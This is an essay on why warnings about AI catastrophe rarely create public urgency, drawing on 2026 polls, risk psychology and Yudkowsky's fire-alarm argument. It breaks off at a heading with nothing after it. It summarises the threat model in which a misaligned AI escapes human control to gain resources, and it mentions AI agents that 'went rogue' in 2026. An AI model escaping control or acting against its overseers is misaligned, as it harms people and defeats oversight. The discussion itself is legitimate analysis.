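# Why Arguments About AI Risk Often Fail to Create Urgency, and What Fear Does in Social Movements

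## Believing in a risk, worrying about it, and treating it as urgent

Since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, researchers, company heads and campaigners have warned repeatedly that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Most people tell pollsters that this worries them, but far fewer treat it as something to act on. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked back on three years of such warnings and found no mass mobilisation. They had hoped for one, as the lead authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to get the public involved in AI risk.

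People can accept a warning and carry on as before. Psychologists and researchers who study social movements have seen this with smoking, nuclear weapons and climate change. Carrying on is sometimes a mistake, but it can also be reasonable for someone who doubts the warning or sees nothing useful to do about it.

### The argument in brief

The AI risk argument comes in many versions, and most of them share something like these five premises:

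1. Companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at nearly all mental work, and they may succeed.
2. Nobody yet has a reliable way to make such a system pursue the aims its makers intend.
3. A very capable system with the wrong aims could escape human control and do enormous damage, since almost any aim is easier to reach with more resources and less interference.
4. The loss of control might be permanent, which would leave people no chance to learn from the first failure and try again.
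5. Competition between companies and between countries pushes developers to go ahead before anyone has solved the control problem.

The conclusion is that a catastrophe is possible without changes such as slower development or binding safety rules. Critics dispute every premise. The argument also contains an easily missed claim about timing. If mistakes may be irreversible and competition leaves little room to wait, the useful time to act is before anyone builds the dangerous system. Someone who thinks the danger is real but expects such systems in fifty years can accept most of the premises and still put the matter off without contradiction.

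### Belief, concern, salience, urgency, mobilisation

A nurse might read the argument for AI risk in a magazine and find it sound. If asked, she would put the chance of disaster at perhaps one in twenty. She believes the danger is real, but she may worry about it no more than she worries about asteroid strikes.

Suppose that a news story later unsettles her, and she tells a pollster that she is "very concerned" about AI. Pollsters measure concern by asking people whether something worries them. The same evening she thinks about what will decide her vote and comes up with the rent, her mother's care and the staffing on her ward. AI has little salience for her. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems that people name or vote on. Unlike with concern, issues compete for salience, because a list of top problems has only so many places.

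A year later, AI is on her list. She may still assume that there is plenty of time, or that engineers and legislators have the problem in hand. If so, she lacks urgency, the judgement and accompanying feeling that one must act now and that delay is harmful. Even if she does come to feel urgency, she may lie awake with no group to join, no bill to support and no colleague who wants to talk about it. She cannot mobilise alone, because mobilisation is the process by which concerned people come to act together.

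People can also skip the first step and mobilise on an AI issue without holding the belief the argument starts from. For example, a farmer who has never heard of the AI risk argument may organise his whole county against a data centre (the warehouse of computers on which AI systems run).

### How many people are worried, and by what

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of American adults released on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% "very" and 35% "somewhat" concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of October 2026, 62% of voters agreed with a similar statement, that AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk.

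Both questions use the word "could", which sets a low bar. The nurse with her one-in-twenty estimate would meet it, and so would a person who puts the chance at one in a thousand but finds even that unpleasant. Trippenbach and colleagues, reviewing earlier surveys, report that around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, yet the public, like the experts, considers catastrophic outcomes unlikely. A person can hold both views, so nobody can read the 73% as the share of Americans who expect a disaster, or even as the share who accept the five premises.

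The worry is also spread over several dangers. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using the models against others. Only the fear of autonomous systems closely matches the AI risk argument.

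Most Americans want AI companies to go slower. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports on an autumn 2026 survey by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC), in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

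Support for halting AI development depends a good deal on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac gave respondents four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. In the CBS News/YouGov survey, very few people wanted to stop AI completely. These results are compatible because Quinnipiac's option is a temporary, conditional pause on the most powerful systems, while a complete stop would also give up the medical discoveries that many CBS respondents hoped for. Most CBS respondents also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the 30% as support for a permanent ban or the CBS result as rejection of any pause.

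Even more people support rules. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted to require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. So a lack of public support cannot explain why politicians face so little pressure.

Concern can stop short of urgency, as it seems to for Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota whom the Associated Press interviewed for its story. He expects self-driving trucks to run on his interstate around the clock, and he fears for his job. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which machines turn on humanity, and then added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He recognizes the danger but lacks efficacy, the belief that some response would work and that he could carry it out.

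### How AI ranks against other problems

The Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. Respondents ranked the use of AI as less important than problems such as war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The result helps the argument of Trippenbach and colleagues, who report it, that campaigners should talk about everyday harms instead of extinction. But a 2019 survey by other researchers also found low salience, and American data from the autumn of 2026 lean the same way.

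The best of those data come from a Pew Research Center survey that asked about both worry and voting. Pew interviewed 5,062 adults, 3,917 of them registered voters, between 28 September and 4 October (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*). Half of the adults were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative*). Among the registered voters, 44% called AI very important to their vote in the coming congressional elections (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, and the economy came first with 84%.

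A figure of 44% can be compatible with low salience, because respondents going down a list can mark every item "very important". An open-ended question is a harder test, because people have to think of the issue themselves. When Pew asked voters an open-ended question about the midterms, the economy came first and government ethics came second with just 9%, according to UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues*, which summarises a report by the broadcaster NDTV. AI therefore cannot have had more than 9%. The share of people for whom AI matters falls from about half to under a tenth as the question becomes more demanding. Since Pew's items concern AI in general or its economic role, the share with catastrophe in mind is presumably smaller still.

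Other pollsters found similar top issues. In an AP-NORC survey less than four weeks before the election, about eight in ten voters named the economy or the cost of living among their top issues, and about two-thirds named healthcare and the war with Iran (KSAT, *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change in Washington*, 2026). AI ranked well behind living costs in AP-NORC's polling (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). In the election day exit poll on 3 November, voters most often chose the economy as the most important issue, followed by the state of democracy (CBS News, 2026).

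Some evidence points the other way. UA.News also reports that the pollster Emerson found AI regulation directly behind immigration and gasoline prices among the issues that mattered to voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important one. Large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed having one built in their community. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, both made data centres central to their campaigns.

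This salience is real, but it only partly reflects concern about AI risk. People who oppose a local data centre are more likely to think AI will do more harm than good. But earlier CBS News polling traced the scepticism to concerns about the environment and the use of local resources, and a voter can have those concerns while thinking that talk of human extinction is nonsense.

A low rank matters for policy. Trippenbach and colleagues cite political science research which found that elites and institutions largely determine the outcome on issues the public ranks low. But the rank is an imperfect measure of what people care about. Voters have little use for an issue in an election if the parties do not clearly differ on it, and in the AP-NORC poll about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, while nearly two in ten trusted both equally. The data-centre results suggest that voters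 will treat AI as a reason for their vote once a candidate offers them a concrete choice.

A low place on voters' lists of concerns is not peculiar to AI. In October Gallup asked 1,057 registered voters how important 11 issues were to their vote. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led the list. Climate change came last, with 29% calling it extremely important, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*. Yet climate campaigners have had decades to make their case, with a large scientific consensus and visible damage to point to. A low ranking does not prove that the public has heard the case and rejected it, and it is not obviously irrational to put this month's bills above a disaster that may never come.

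### Whether the events of 2026 changed opinion

The share of people who worry about losing control of AI seems to have stayed roughly the same in 2026, even though AI agents had gone rogue and heads of leading AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown. It was 62% in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, about the same as in August 2025, and Trippenbach and colleagues had already described a steady level near 60% in polls going back to 2023. Quinnipiac found 73%, but it asked a different question, so the higher figure can't be counted as a rise. On a question Quinnipiac had asked before, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

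Other measures did rise. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports an increase in its title. In the survey, conducted 18–21 September, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call the risks very serious. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that, in Gallup's data, the share of workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year to 27%.

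Two explanations could reconcile these results. People who were already worried may have become more worried, which would not change their answers to a question about whether AI "could" endanger humanity. Or worry about jobs and everyday harms may have grown while worry about extinction did not. The Gallup figure favours the second explanation, though a single trend is weak evidence.

No polling series on AI and human survival shows a rise comparable to the 2026 increase in concern about gasoline prices. When Pew Research Center asked Americans the same question over time, the share who were very concerned about the price of gas and energy rose from 43% in January, before the conflict with Iran, to 60% by July and 74% by early October. Drivers saw those prices every time they filled the tank.

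AI probably did become a more salient issue. In mid-2025 it ranked low on the Seismic Foundation's list, and by the autumn of 2026 candidates were winning major races with campaigns focused on data centres. We can only guess how much its salience rose, because the surveys before and after differ in wording and in the countries they cover. Most likely, AI came to matter more in politics in 2026, mainly because of data centres and jobs, while the number of people who fear for humanity's survival stayed about the same.

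### The steps from argument to policy

Several things have to happen for the AI risk argument to change policy through the public, and each can fail for its own reasons.

- **Belief.** People have to hear the argument and find it credible. They may have good grounds for doubting it, or may take the calm of others as a sign that nothing is wrong.
- **Feeling.** The belief has to register as a danger to oneself or to people one cares about. A low probability of an event without precedent may not.
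- **Intention.** The feeling has to turn into a decision to do some particular thing. Fear can also make people avoid the subject, especially if, like the truck driver in Minnesota, they see nothing that they could do.
- **Collective action.** People with the same intention have to find each other, agree on a demand and keep going.
- **Institutional change.** A company, a legislature or a group of governments has to give way, against the pull of money, habit and rivalry.

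In the polls, far more people say AI worries them than let it decide their vote. The polls cannot show at which step between the two the others drop out, because a person who never felt the danger and a person who felt it and despaired may give the same answers. Telling them apart requires experiments and the record of campaigns that faced the same problem.

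## Why a risk accepted in argument may not be felt as a danger

A nurse who puts the chance of an AI disaster at one in twenty would refuse to board an aeroplane with the same chance of crashing, yet she feels calm about AI. Psychologists have proposed many explanations for this kind of calm, most of them from research on other dangers.

### Judging a risk and feeling it

People judge a risk mostly by how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The fear, dread or unease they feel about it depends much more on how easily they can picture the harm, whether they have lived through something like it, and how soon they expect it. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues argued in *Risk as Feelings* (2001) that the judgement and the feeling can differ because they have different causes, and that when they differ, the feeling often drives behaviour. For example, many people fear flying and relax in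 cars, even though they know that cars are more dangerous.

A card game experiment from the neurologist Antonio Damasio's laboratory suggests that knowledge may do little to guide behavior without feeling. Players drew from four decks. Two paid $100 a card but contained occasional huge losses, so anyone who kept choosing them lost money in the long run. The other two paid $50 a card and were safer. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a $100 deck, and they mostly learned to avoid those decks. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, showed no such reaction. They understood the game and wanted to win, but they returned to the $100 decks sooner after a loss than healthy players did, and they often went bankrupt.

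Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the brain damage may have harmed these patients' decisions in some other way. They also point out that Damasio's team designed the game to reward fear. With different payoffs, the fearless patients would have won, much as investors who were too nervous to buy shares have missed large gains. So a lack of fear does not prove that someone is making a mistake.

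### The affect heuristic

Psychologists call a faint sense that something is good or bad "affect." *Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2003) describes how people consult this sense instead of weighing the evidence, a shortcut it calls the affect heuristic. One sign of it is that people who consider a technology risky also tend to consider it useless, even though risk and benefit tend to go together in reality, because people tolerate a dangerous activity only if they benefit from it.

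Even experts' judgments of risk tend to follow their feelings. Slovic and others asked British toxicologists to rate 30 chemicals as good or bad, and then to judge the risk from an exposure less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to worry a regulator. Of the 97 toxicologists, 95 tended to give higher risks to the chemicals they had rated as bad, though they might have called every risk tiny at such a low exposure.

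In 2000 Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested the idea by telling people only about the benefits, or only about the risks, of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. People who read that a technology was highly beneficial then judged it less risky, although they had learned nothing new about its risks. In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,552 participants and found the same overall pattern. One of the four predictions failed, because reading that a technology had low benefits did not make it seem riskier. Efendic and colleagues also stress that neither experiment shows that affect caused the changes in judgment. People might have reasoned, for instance, that engineers take more care with a useful technology.

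### Probability neglect

If fear comes from picturing an outcome, the odds should make little difference to it, because people picture the same electric shock whether its chance is 1% or 99%. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this probability neglect. The best-known evidence comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), in which Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a brief, painful shock. As the chance went from 1% to 99%, the amount rose from $1 to $18 for the cash loss, but only from $7 to $10 for the shock. Earlier experimenters had measured people's heart rate and sweating while they waited for real shocks. People reacted more strongly when they expected a stronger shock, but the stated probability made no difference unless it was zero.

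The evidence since then is mixed. Rottenstreich and Hsee had also found that people preferred cash to a more emotionally appealing prize when both were certain, but preferred the appealing prize when both were unlikely. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists one failed attempt to reproduce this result. The attempt was part of *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), which retested well-known findings on about 7,000 people each, and it found a very small effect in the opposite direction. The register lists no repeat of the comparison between shocks and cash.

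Two studies that used real unpleasant outcomes had different results. In *A shocking experiment* (2007), people chose between lotteries with electric shocks, and they weighted the probabilities much as people in other studies had weighted them for money. In *Money does not stink*, people gambled with bad smells and with sums of money they considered equally unpleasant to lose. They were less sensitive to probability when gambling with the smells.

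Probability neglect cannot explain why people are calm about AI, because someone who vividly pictured an AI catastrophe and ignored the odds would be terrified even at one in a thousand. But if the finding holds, campaigners might persuade the nurse to raise her estimate from one in twenty to one in five without changing how she feels.

The format of a risk estimate may matter more than its size. Slovic and others gave clinicians an estimate of a psychiatric patient's risk of violence after discharge. Among those who read that "20 out of every 100" similar patients would commit violence, 41% refused to discharge the patient, compared with 21% of those who read that such patients had a "20% chance" of doing so. In follow-up studies, the first wording led people to imagine someone "going crazy and killing someone", while the percentage led them to imagine one person who would probably harm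 nobody. Estimates of AI risk are usually percentages too, and give readers just as little to picture.

### Scope insensitivity and psychic numbing

In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups what they would pay to stop migratory birds from drowning in oil ponds. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and the third 200,000. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88. The usual explanation is that people pictured a single bird soaked in oil and based their answer on how that image made them feel. The tendency for concern to grow far more slowly than the size of the harm is called scope insensitivity.

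But the survey had also told respondents that even 200,000 birds were only about 2% of the population, so they may reasonably have treated all three losses as small. Economists who defend such surveys reply that in well-designed ones, people usually offer more money for larger benefits. In a related 2004 study, Hsee and Rottenstreich asked people to value a gift and found that its size mattered less if it was a set of music books than if it was cash. FORRT's *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* classes a 2021 replication as mixed, with an effect in the predicted direction that accounted for about 1% of the variation in answers.

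PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, applies scope insensitivity to extinction in its guide *The difficult psychology of existential risk*. The guide argues that a 1% chance of eight billion deaths should count as much as the certain death of 80 million people, but that nobody feels it that way. Scope insensitivity could explain why people fear extinction no more than an ordinary disaster, but not why they fear it less than a rent increase.

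Psychic numbing differs from scope insensitivity, though writers often confuse the two. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used the term for the loss of feeling that Hiroshima survivors described to him. One man had felt almost nothing while cremating large numbers of bodies, and years later was horrified to remember how businesslike he had been. Slovic extended the term to people who read about mass death from far away, arguing that feeling fades as the victims become a statistic.

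In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, Loewenstein and Slovic gave people the chance to donate to famine relief. Those who read about one named girl gave $2.38 on average, and those who read statistics about millions gave $1.14. When Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the study in 2023, they found no such difference. Lifton's observation about Hiroshima survivors is also hard to apply to AI. The survivors went numb because they had seen too much death, an experience most people who hear the AI risk argument haven't had.

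### Exponential growth bias

People tend to badly underestimate how large something will become when it grows by a constant percentage. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people the first few values of a fast-growing series, such as an index of pollution, and asked them to extend it. In many conditions two-thirds of the answers were below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth did not help. Trippenbach and colleagues cite later work that found the same bias in highly educated people who knew about it.

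People tend to underestimate exponential growth. This is one of the better-supported findings in this section, and the mistake can affect support for policy. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found that Americans underestimated how fast cases were multiplying during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants who were helped to avoid the mistake became more supportive of social distancing.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the bias also weakens warnings such as *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems speed up their own development. In their view, readers have no intuition for that kind of growth, so the story feels unrealistic. This is plausible, since an ability that doubled every four months would grow eightfold in a year and more than 500-fold in three. But the bias mainly distorts beliefs about timing, and people can be right about timing and still feel unmoved. Expecting AI progress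 to slow down is also not an error. Most Americans already tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, so they are at least partly aware of its speed.

### Psychological distance

Fear grows as a danger approaches, even if the danger itself stays the same. In a 1971 experiment, people learned that they would receive a strong shock in 3, 6 or 12 minutes, and those with the longest wait had the lowest heart rates. In another study, Ned Welch offered students $1 to tell a joke in front of their class the following week. Nine agreed and 49 refused. When the day came, six of the nine backed out, while none of the 49 changed their minds.

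Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman proposed that people think more abstractly about things that are psychologically distant, meaning things that are far away in time or place, involve people unlike themselves, or seem unlikely. An abstraction is less frightening than an image, and AI catastrophe seems distant in several of these ways.

Climate campaigners spent years trying to make their issue feel closer, with uneven results. In 2023, van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute reviewed the evidence and concluded that most people already saw climate change as close, and that those who saw it as distant were not consistently less willing to act. The laboratory results about fear are solid, but they concern waits of minutes or days, so it is unclear whether moving a forecast from 2045 to 2030 would frighten anyone.

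### The finite pool of worry

People may have a limited capacity for worry. Elke Weber, who co-wrote *Risk as Feelings*, proposed in 2006 that as people worry more about one risk, they worry less about others. Her evidence included farmers in Argentina, who became less worried about the climate as they became more worried about politics. On this account, the nurse has little worry left for AI because she is already worried about her rent and her mother's care.

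COVID-19 provided a large natural test of whether people have a finite pool of worry, because a frightening new danger reached nearly everyone within weeks. If the pool were finite, worry about climate change should have dropped. Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same British respondents before and during the pandemic and found little change in their views on climate change. Sisco and colleagues (2023) measured worry and attention separately, and found that as attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not.

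The American polls of 2026 fit this result. Worry about gasoline prices rose steeply, but worry about losing control of AI did not fall to match. This evidence is only suggestive, because the figures come from different pollsters. Still, a limit on attention would explain how most people can worry about an issue that few of them name unprompted as a problem.

### Avoiding thoughts of death

Terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg and others developed in the 1980s, holds that awareness of death causes people intense anxiety, which they keep away by clinging to beliefs that give their lives meaning. In an early study, judges who had just answered two questions about their own death set bail for a minor offence about nine times higher than other judges did.

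This is the first explanation Trippenbach and colleagues give for why extinction warnings fail. They argue that a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" (the title of a 2025 book about AI) gets attention but then triggers defences that make people dismiss it. They suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with such a message, and that people in AI safety are unusual because they can.

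The evidence for the theory is too weak for Trippenbach and colleagues to rely on it as heavily as they do. In Many Labs 4, researchers at 17 laboratories retested one of its central findings, that Americans who have written about their own death more strongly prefer someone who praises the United States to someone who criticises it. With about 1,550 participants, they could not reproduce the effect, even at laboratories advised by the original researchers. Most Americans also readily tell pollsters that AI might threaten human survival, although answering a poll takes a few seconds and doesn't require them to dwell on the subject. Studies of conversations in cancer care do support the simpler claim that people dislike talking about death.

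### Why an AI catastrophe is not feared more

From the late 1970s, Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as whether exposure was voluntary and how well scientists understood the danger. Most of the variation in the ratings fell along two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread combined a lack of control, the potential for catastrophe and the feeling of dread itself. Unfamiliarity was high for dangers that were new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to do harm. Nuclear reactor accidents scored high on both. Dread had the most influence on how the public saw a hazard and whether they would accept it.

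An AI catastrophe seems to belong at the far corner of this map. By definition it would be out of control, it could kill everyone, and nothing like it has happened before. So we would expect people to be very frightened of it.

What Slovic measured explains part of the puzzle. He asked people to rate hazards on a list, much as a pollster asks whether AI is worrying or needs rules. Most Americans say that they are concerned about AI and want safety rules, which is roughly what his map would suggest. But Slovic did not design the map to predict which dangers people would think of unprompted or give up a weekend for. Delayed effects also make a hazard count as more unfamiliar on the map, which should make it more alarming, but people waiting for a shock were calmer when it was further off.

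Even so, AI risk provokes less alarm than nuclear power once did, and researchers and campaigners have suggested several reasons.

**No remembered cases.** People who have been through a flood or an earthquake are much more likely to insure against another, even when they think it no more likely than their neighbours do. People without such memories are hard to persuade, and insurers struggle to sell flood cover even at heavily subsidised prices. The public knew what a nuclear weapon had done to Hiroshima, and as Trippenbach and colleagues point out, millions of people in the 1980s could still remember bombed cities. AI has no equivalent. The lack of remembered cases is probably the best of the explanations, though genetic engineering caused fierce public controversy without a remembered disaster. When AI agents went rogue in 2026, fear for human survival did not clearly rise, perhaps because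 those incidents looked nothing like the catastrophe people had been warned about.

**Science fiction.** Films can make the idea of machines turning on humanity more vivid, but they also present it as entertainment. One commenter on the forum post *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* ("x-risks" are existential risks, and AGI is artificial general intelligence) found the arguments "pretty convincing" and had no coherent reply to them, "but the conclusion just sounded silly." PauseAI adds that the hero wins in most such films. By contrast, the Minnesota truck driver who brought up *Terminator* seemed more uneasy for having seen it. These anecdotes conflict, so they don't show whether such films make people more or less worried overall.

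A person who hears the word "AI" may think of the chatbot that helped her with a job application, which is familiar and under her control. If the affect heuristic works as Slovic describes, her good experience will also make an AI catastrophe seem less likely to her. This prediction follows from the experiments on nuclear power and food preservatives. But chatbots spread quickly after 2022, and the share of people worried about losing control of AI held steady. If familiarity had a strong calming effect, that share should have fallen.

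The lack of an inborn fear of AI may slow people's alarm, but it does not rule it out. Monkeys raised in a laboratory learn to fear snakes almost at once by watching another monkey's fright, but they do not learn to fear flowers that way. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that people may likewise be slow to fear dangers that evolution did not prepare them for, such as cars and cigarettes, and PauseAI says the same about superintelligent AI. Yet the American public panicked over Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, even though evolution had not prepared anyone for it and experts considered it a minor risk.

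The risk consultant Peter Sandman put more weight on outrage, which people feel when someone imposes a risk on them that they did not choose, cannot control and think unfair. His account fits the fights over data centres. A data centre is not very deadly, but residents can see it, and a company decided to put it there. An AI catastrophe may provoke less outrage because people cannot see it in the same way, and it would threaten those building AI along with everyone else.

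### Which explanations researchers have tested on AI

Almost all of these mechanisms come from work on other risks. Trippenbach and colleagues apply three of them to AI: avoidance of death, exponential growth bias and the self-reference effect (people remember information better when they can relate it to their own lives). They support all three with older experiments on other subjects. They also tested messages about AI risk, and extinction ranked last, but the ranking cannot show whether any of these mechanisms was the cause, or which one. PauseAI offers its list as practical advice to campaigners and tests none of it.

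The closest thing to direct evidence is about how people respond to vivid cases. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through three years of public warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, then rose when newspapers reported on suicides connected with chatbots. Parents can easily picture such a death, but people also search for what is in the news, so the rise may reflect press coverage more than fear.

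A proper test would ask the same people how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, how afraid of it they are, and what they have done about it. Researchers could then vary one thing at a time, such as the expected date or the vividness of the description, and see whether fear changed while the estimated likelihood did not. Without the question about likelihood, researchers cannot distinguish people who accept the argument but feel no fear from people who are calm because they doubt it. The second group may be large, since the public on the whole thinks a catastrophe unlikely.

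## Other people's calm, and doubts about the argument

People may doubt the AI risk argument because they have found a fault in it, or because nobody around them seems alarmed. The nurse who read about AI in a magazine might take the article more seriously if her colleagues were discussing it at lunch. They aren't, so she may conclude that they know something she doesn't. Whether that is a mistake depends on why they are calm.

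### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in questionnaires in a waiting room, then let smoke in through a vent. Some students were alone, some sat with two other real participants, and some sat with two actors who glanced at the smoke and went on writing. According to *Bystander Apathy*, a blog post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, 75% of the students who were alone left to report the smoke, while someone reported it in 38% of the groups of three real participants, and 10% of the students sitting with actors did so.

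In five of the eight groups of three, nobody left to report the smoke, even when it made them cough. If each person had a 75% chance of reporting it regardless of the others, at least one person would have done so in 98% of the groups. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is very large.

Students who stayed told the experimenters they had taken the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour. Two suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room. Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, quotes these answers in *Beyond Fire Alarms*. The answers suggest that the calm of the others changed what the students thought they were seeing, and that the students were not knowingly hiding their fear.

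The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately worry but each takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. A student sees two people writing and assumes they have judged the smoke harmless, while they assume the same about him. According to an online textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, people in this situation mistakenly believe that others have information they lack, when the others are just as unsure.

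Calm can still be good evidence. Suppose that a person who has looked into the AI risk argument is twice as likely to be calm if the argument is wrong as if it is right. The nurse starts by giving the argument a one in twenty chance of being right. One calm colleague who has looked into it should lower her estimate to about one in forty, and ten who did so independently should lower it to about one in 20,000. But if nine of the ten are calm only because the first one is, she should stay at one in forty. If none of them has thought about the subject, she should stay at one in twenty.

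Pluralistic ignorance is only one reason that groups fail to act. A psychology textbook published by Macmillan describes another of Latané and Darley's experiments, in which participants heard someone in another room apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought that they alone could hear it, 85% went to help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought that four others were listening. Pluralistic ignorance cannot explain the difference, because participants could not see whether the others were calm. Each probably assumed that somebody else would help, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. People who leave AI risk to the engineers and the government may be making the same assumption.

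Bystanders often respond better outside the laboratory. According to Skeptoid, a podcast about popular misconceptions, news outlets declared the bystander effect debunked in 2019, after researchers observed real public conflicts and found that bystanders nearly always helped. That is good reason to doubt that crowds are generally passive. But anybody can recognise a fight, whereas people have to work out whether the signs of AI risk mean anything, as the students had to with the smoke.

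Americans seem to misread each other in a similar way on climate policy. Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber reported in 2022 that 66–80% of Americans supported various major climate policies, while the average American guessed that 37–43% did. People who worry about AI and make the same mistake would think their worry was unusual, even though most people share it.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm argument

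Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applied the smoke experiment to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who see an ambiguous sign of danger hesitate mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish, though they believe that they are simply unsure about the danger.
2. A fire alarm gets them out of the building by creating common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving.
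3. Signs that AGI is near will always be open to dispute, so none of them will create common knowledge in time.
4. People who wait for an agreed sign will therefore still be waiting when someone builds AGI, or very nearly so.
5. Researchers can already do useful work on making AGI safe, so they should start now and put up with the embarrassment.

To support the first two premises, Yudkowsky points out that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door. He could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. If people hesitated because they doubted there was a fire, they should hesitate more at an alarm than at smoke.

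Yudkowsky defends the third premise partly with history. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Most other people knew less and were even more surprised. Yudkowsky thinks "fifty years" usually means that the speaker does not yet see how to do something, which can be true even of an expert until shortly before somebody does it.

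Researchers will not get a warning from their daily work either. It always feels difficult because they work at the limit of their tools, even though better tools soon make last year's hard problems easy. Striking successes are also hard to interpret. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but also that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence.

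Yudkowsky also doubted that confident long-range forecasts rested on much thought. At one conference, he asked a panel of well-known researchers, who had been agreeing that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers. He also cites a survey in which AI researchers asked when machines could do every occupation gave a median of 121 years, while those asked about every task gave 44. But as commenters on his essay pointed out, the first group had just answered questions about a series of individual jobs, which may have led them to give a much later date for the last job to be automated.

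The historical cases are weaker support than they seem, because Yudkowsky chose inventions that arrived sooner than their inventors expected. By contrast, physicists have been predicting practical fusion power within a few decades since the 1950s. Yudkowsky accepts that "fifty years" is sometimes correct but argues that people cannot tell at the time. That is a reason to treat a wide range of dates as possible, including distant ones, but does not by itself show that AGI is near.

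Events since 2017 have supported part of Yudkowsky's argument. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an explainer on AI risk, lists chess, Go, passing the Turing test, making art and driving cars as feats people once expected to show that AGI was close. AI systems have now managed all of them, and people still don't agree that AGI is close. Yudkowsky also predicted that prominent heads of AI research groups would still be dismissing fears of extinction when AGI was almost finished. That prediction has held up less well, since by 2026 some of the best-known company heads were publicly calling for a slowdown, though nobody can say how close AGI was by then.

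In his essay, he also asks readers to imagine that everyone on Earth agreed that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by a certain year, and agreed on what people should do about it. If acting would then feel easy, a reader's present hesitation has little to do with the date. This test is useful, but it changes the evidence as well as the social pressure. Universal agreement would itself be evidence, so a person could reasonably feel more confident in the imagined world even if she did not care how she looked.

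### Grace's reply

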